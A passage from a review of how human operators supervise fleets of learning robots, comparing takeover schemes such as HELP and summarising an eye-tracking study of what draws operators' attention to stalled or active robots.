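*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a robot-gated fleet, with two people supervising 12 robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, flags those that need help and resets their tables. A trained teleoperator stays at the controls and steers the robots. A network also predicts from each robot's observations whether it needs a human to take over, and can flag the robot without the floor operator.

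| Fleet | Who calls for a takeover | People and robots | If nobody is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning while Deploying | A watching person | Not reported; 16 robots | The robot carries on |
| Learning from Fleet Experience, correction stage | A watching person | Not reported; up to 16 robots | Not reported |
| Learning from Fleet Experience, final stage | Nobody; no corrections | Not reported; up to 96 robots | The robot waits for its reset |
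| HELP | A watching person or a network | 2 people, 12 robots | The flagged robot stands by |

In HELP, a flagged robot drops its planned actions and stands by until the teleoperator takes control. With one teleoperator, a second flagged robot has to wait, as in the ThriftyDAgger user study. Qiao and colleagues propose a similar queue for their own robot arms, in which only the robot that needs help pauses.

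On this evidence, large learning fleets do not rely mainly on the robots to decide when to ask for help. One likely reason is that someone has to be in the room anyway to reset the tables, so watching the robots seems to require no extra staff. That reasoning will fail when the robots are spread over many shops or homes.

*HELP* also gives the clearest evidence that a robot's own attempts can increase the benefit of human help. A second network cuts each autonomous attempt into parts and keeps only those that made progress or recovered from a mistake. With the same amount of human correction, adding these parts made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as with corrections alone. Neither of the AgiBot comparisons held the amount of human correction fixed.

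### What draws an operator's eye

If a fleet depends on people noticing trouble, it matters what they look at. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 novices as each watched eight minutes of recorded video. The video showed two robots side by side on the screen, each filmed by three cameras, in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway where the robots searched for a missing person. Afterwards, the participants replayed a sample of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why.

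For each kind of robot activity, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score:

attraction = share of gaze shifts to a robot doing it / share of time it took up

If a robot is idle 20% of the time, but only 10% of the shifts of attention to it from the other robot happen while it is idle, idleness scores 0.5. Fine movements of the arm and gripper and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new.

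This result is awkward for human-gated fleets, because a robot that has stopped making progress often looks idle. People may notice a plug that misses its socket, since precise movements attract their gaze, but overlook a stalled robot. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems caused the longest delays.

The study does not measure how often people miss a failure. Participants never had to intervene, the idle robots were not necessarily in trouble, and there were only two robots to watch. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where people looked. The participants' explanations are less reliable than the eye tracking, and one participant could not tell real memories from those the replay had suggested.

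Participants also differed in which actions drew their attention. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.24 across all 12 participants and between 0.54 and 0.70 among those who watched the same setting. A screen layout that suits one operator or workplace may therefore not suit another. Zhou and colleagues want to use profiles of what draws each operator's attention to adapt robots and screens to that person, but have not yet tested this.

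A computer can easily detect when a robot has stopped moving. Yu and colleagues' evaluators counted more than eight seconds without progress as a failure on three of their five tasks, and a timer could alert an operator at about that point. Like Jiang and colleagues' fixed-threshold rule, a timer would interrupt people more often than necessary, but it would catch the stuck robots that a bored operator overlooks. A person watching is still better at catching a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong object, because that would not set off the timer.
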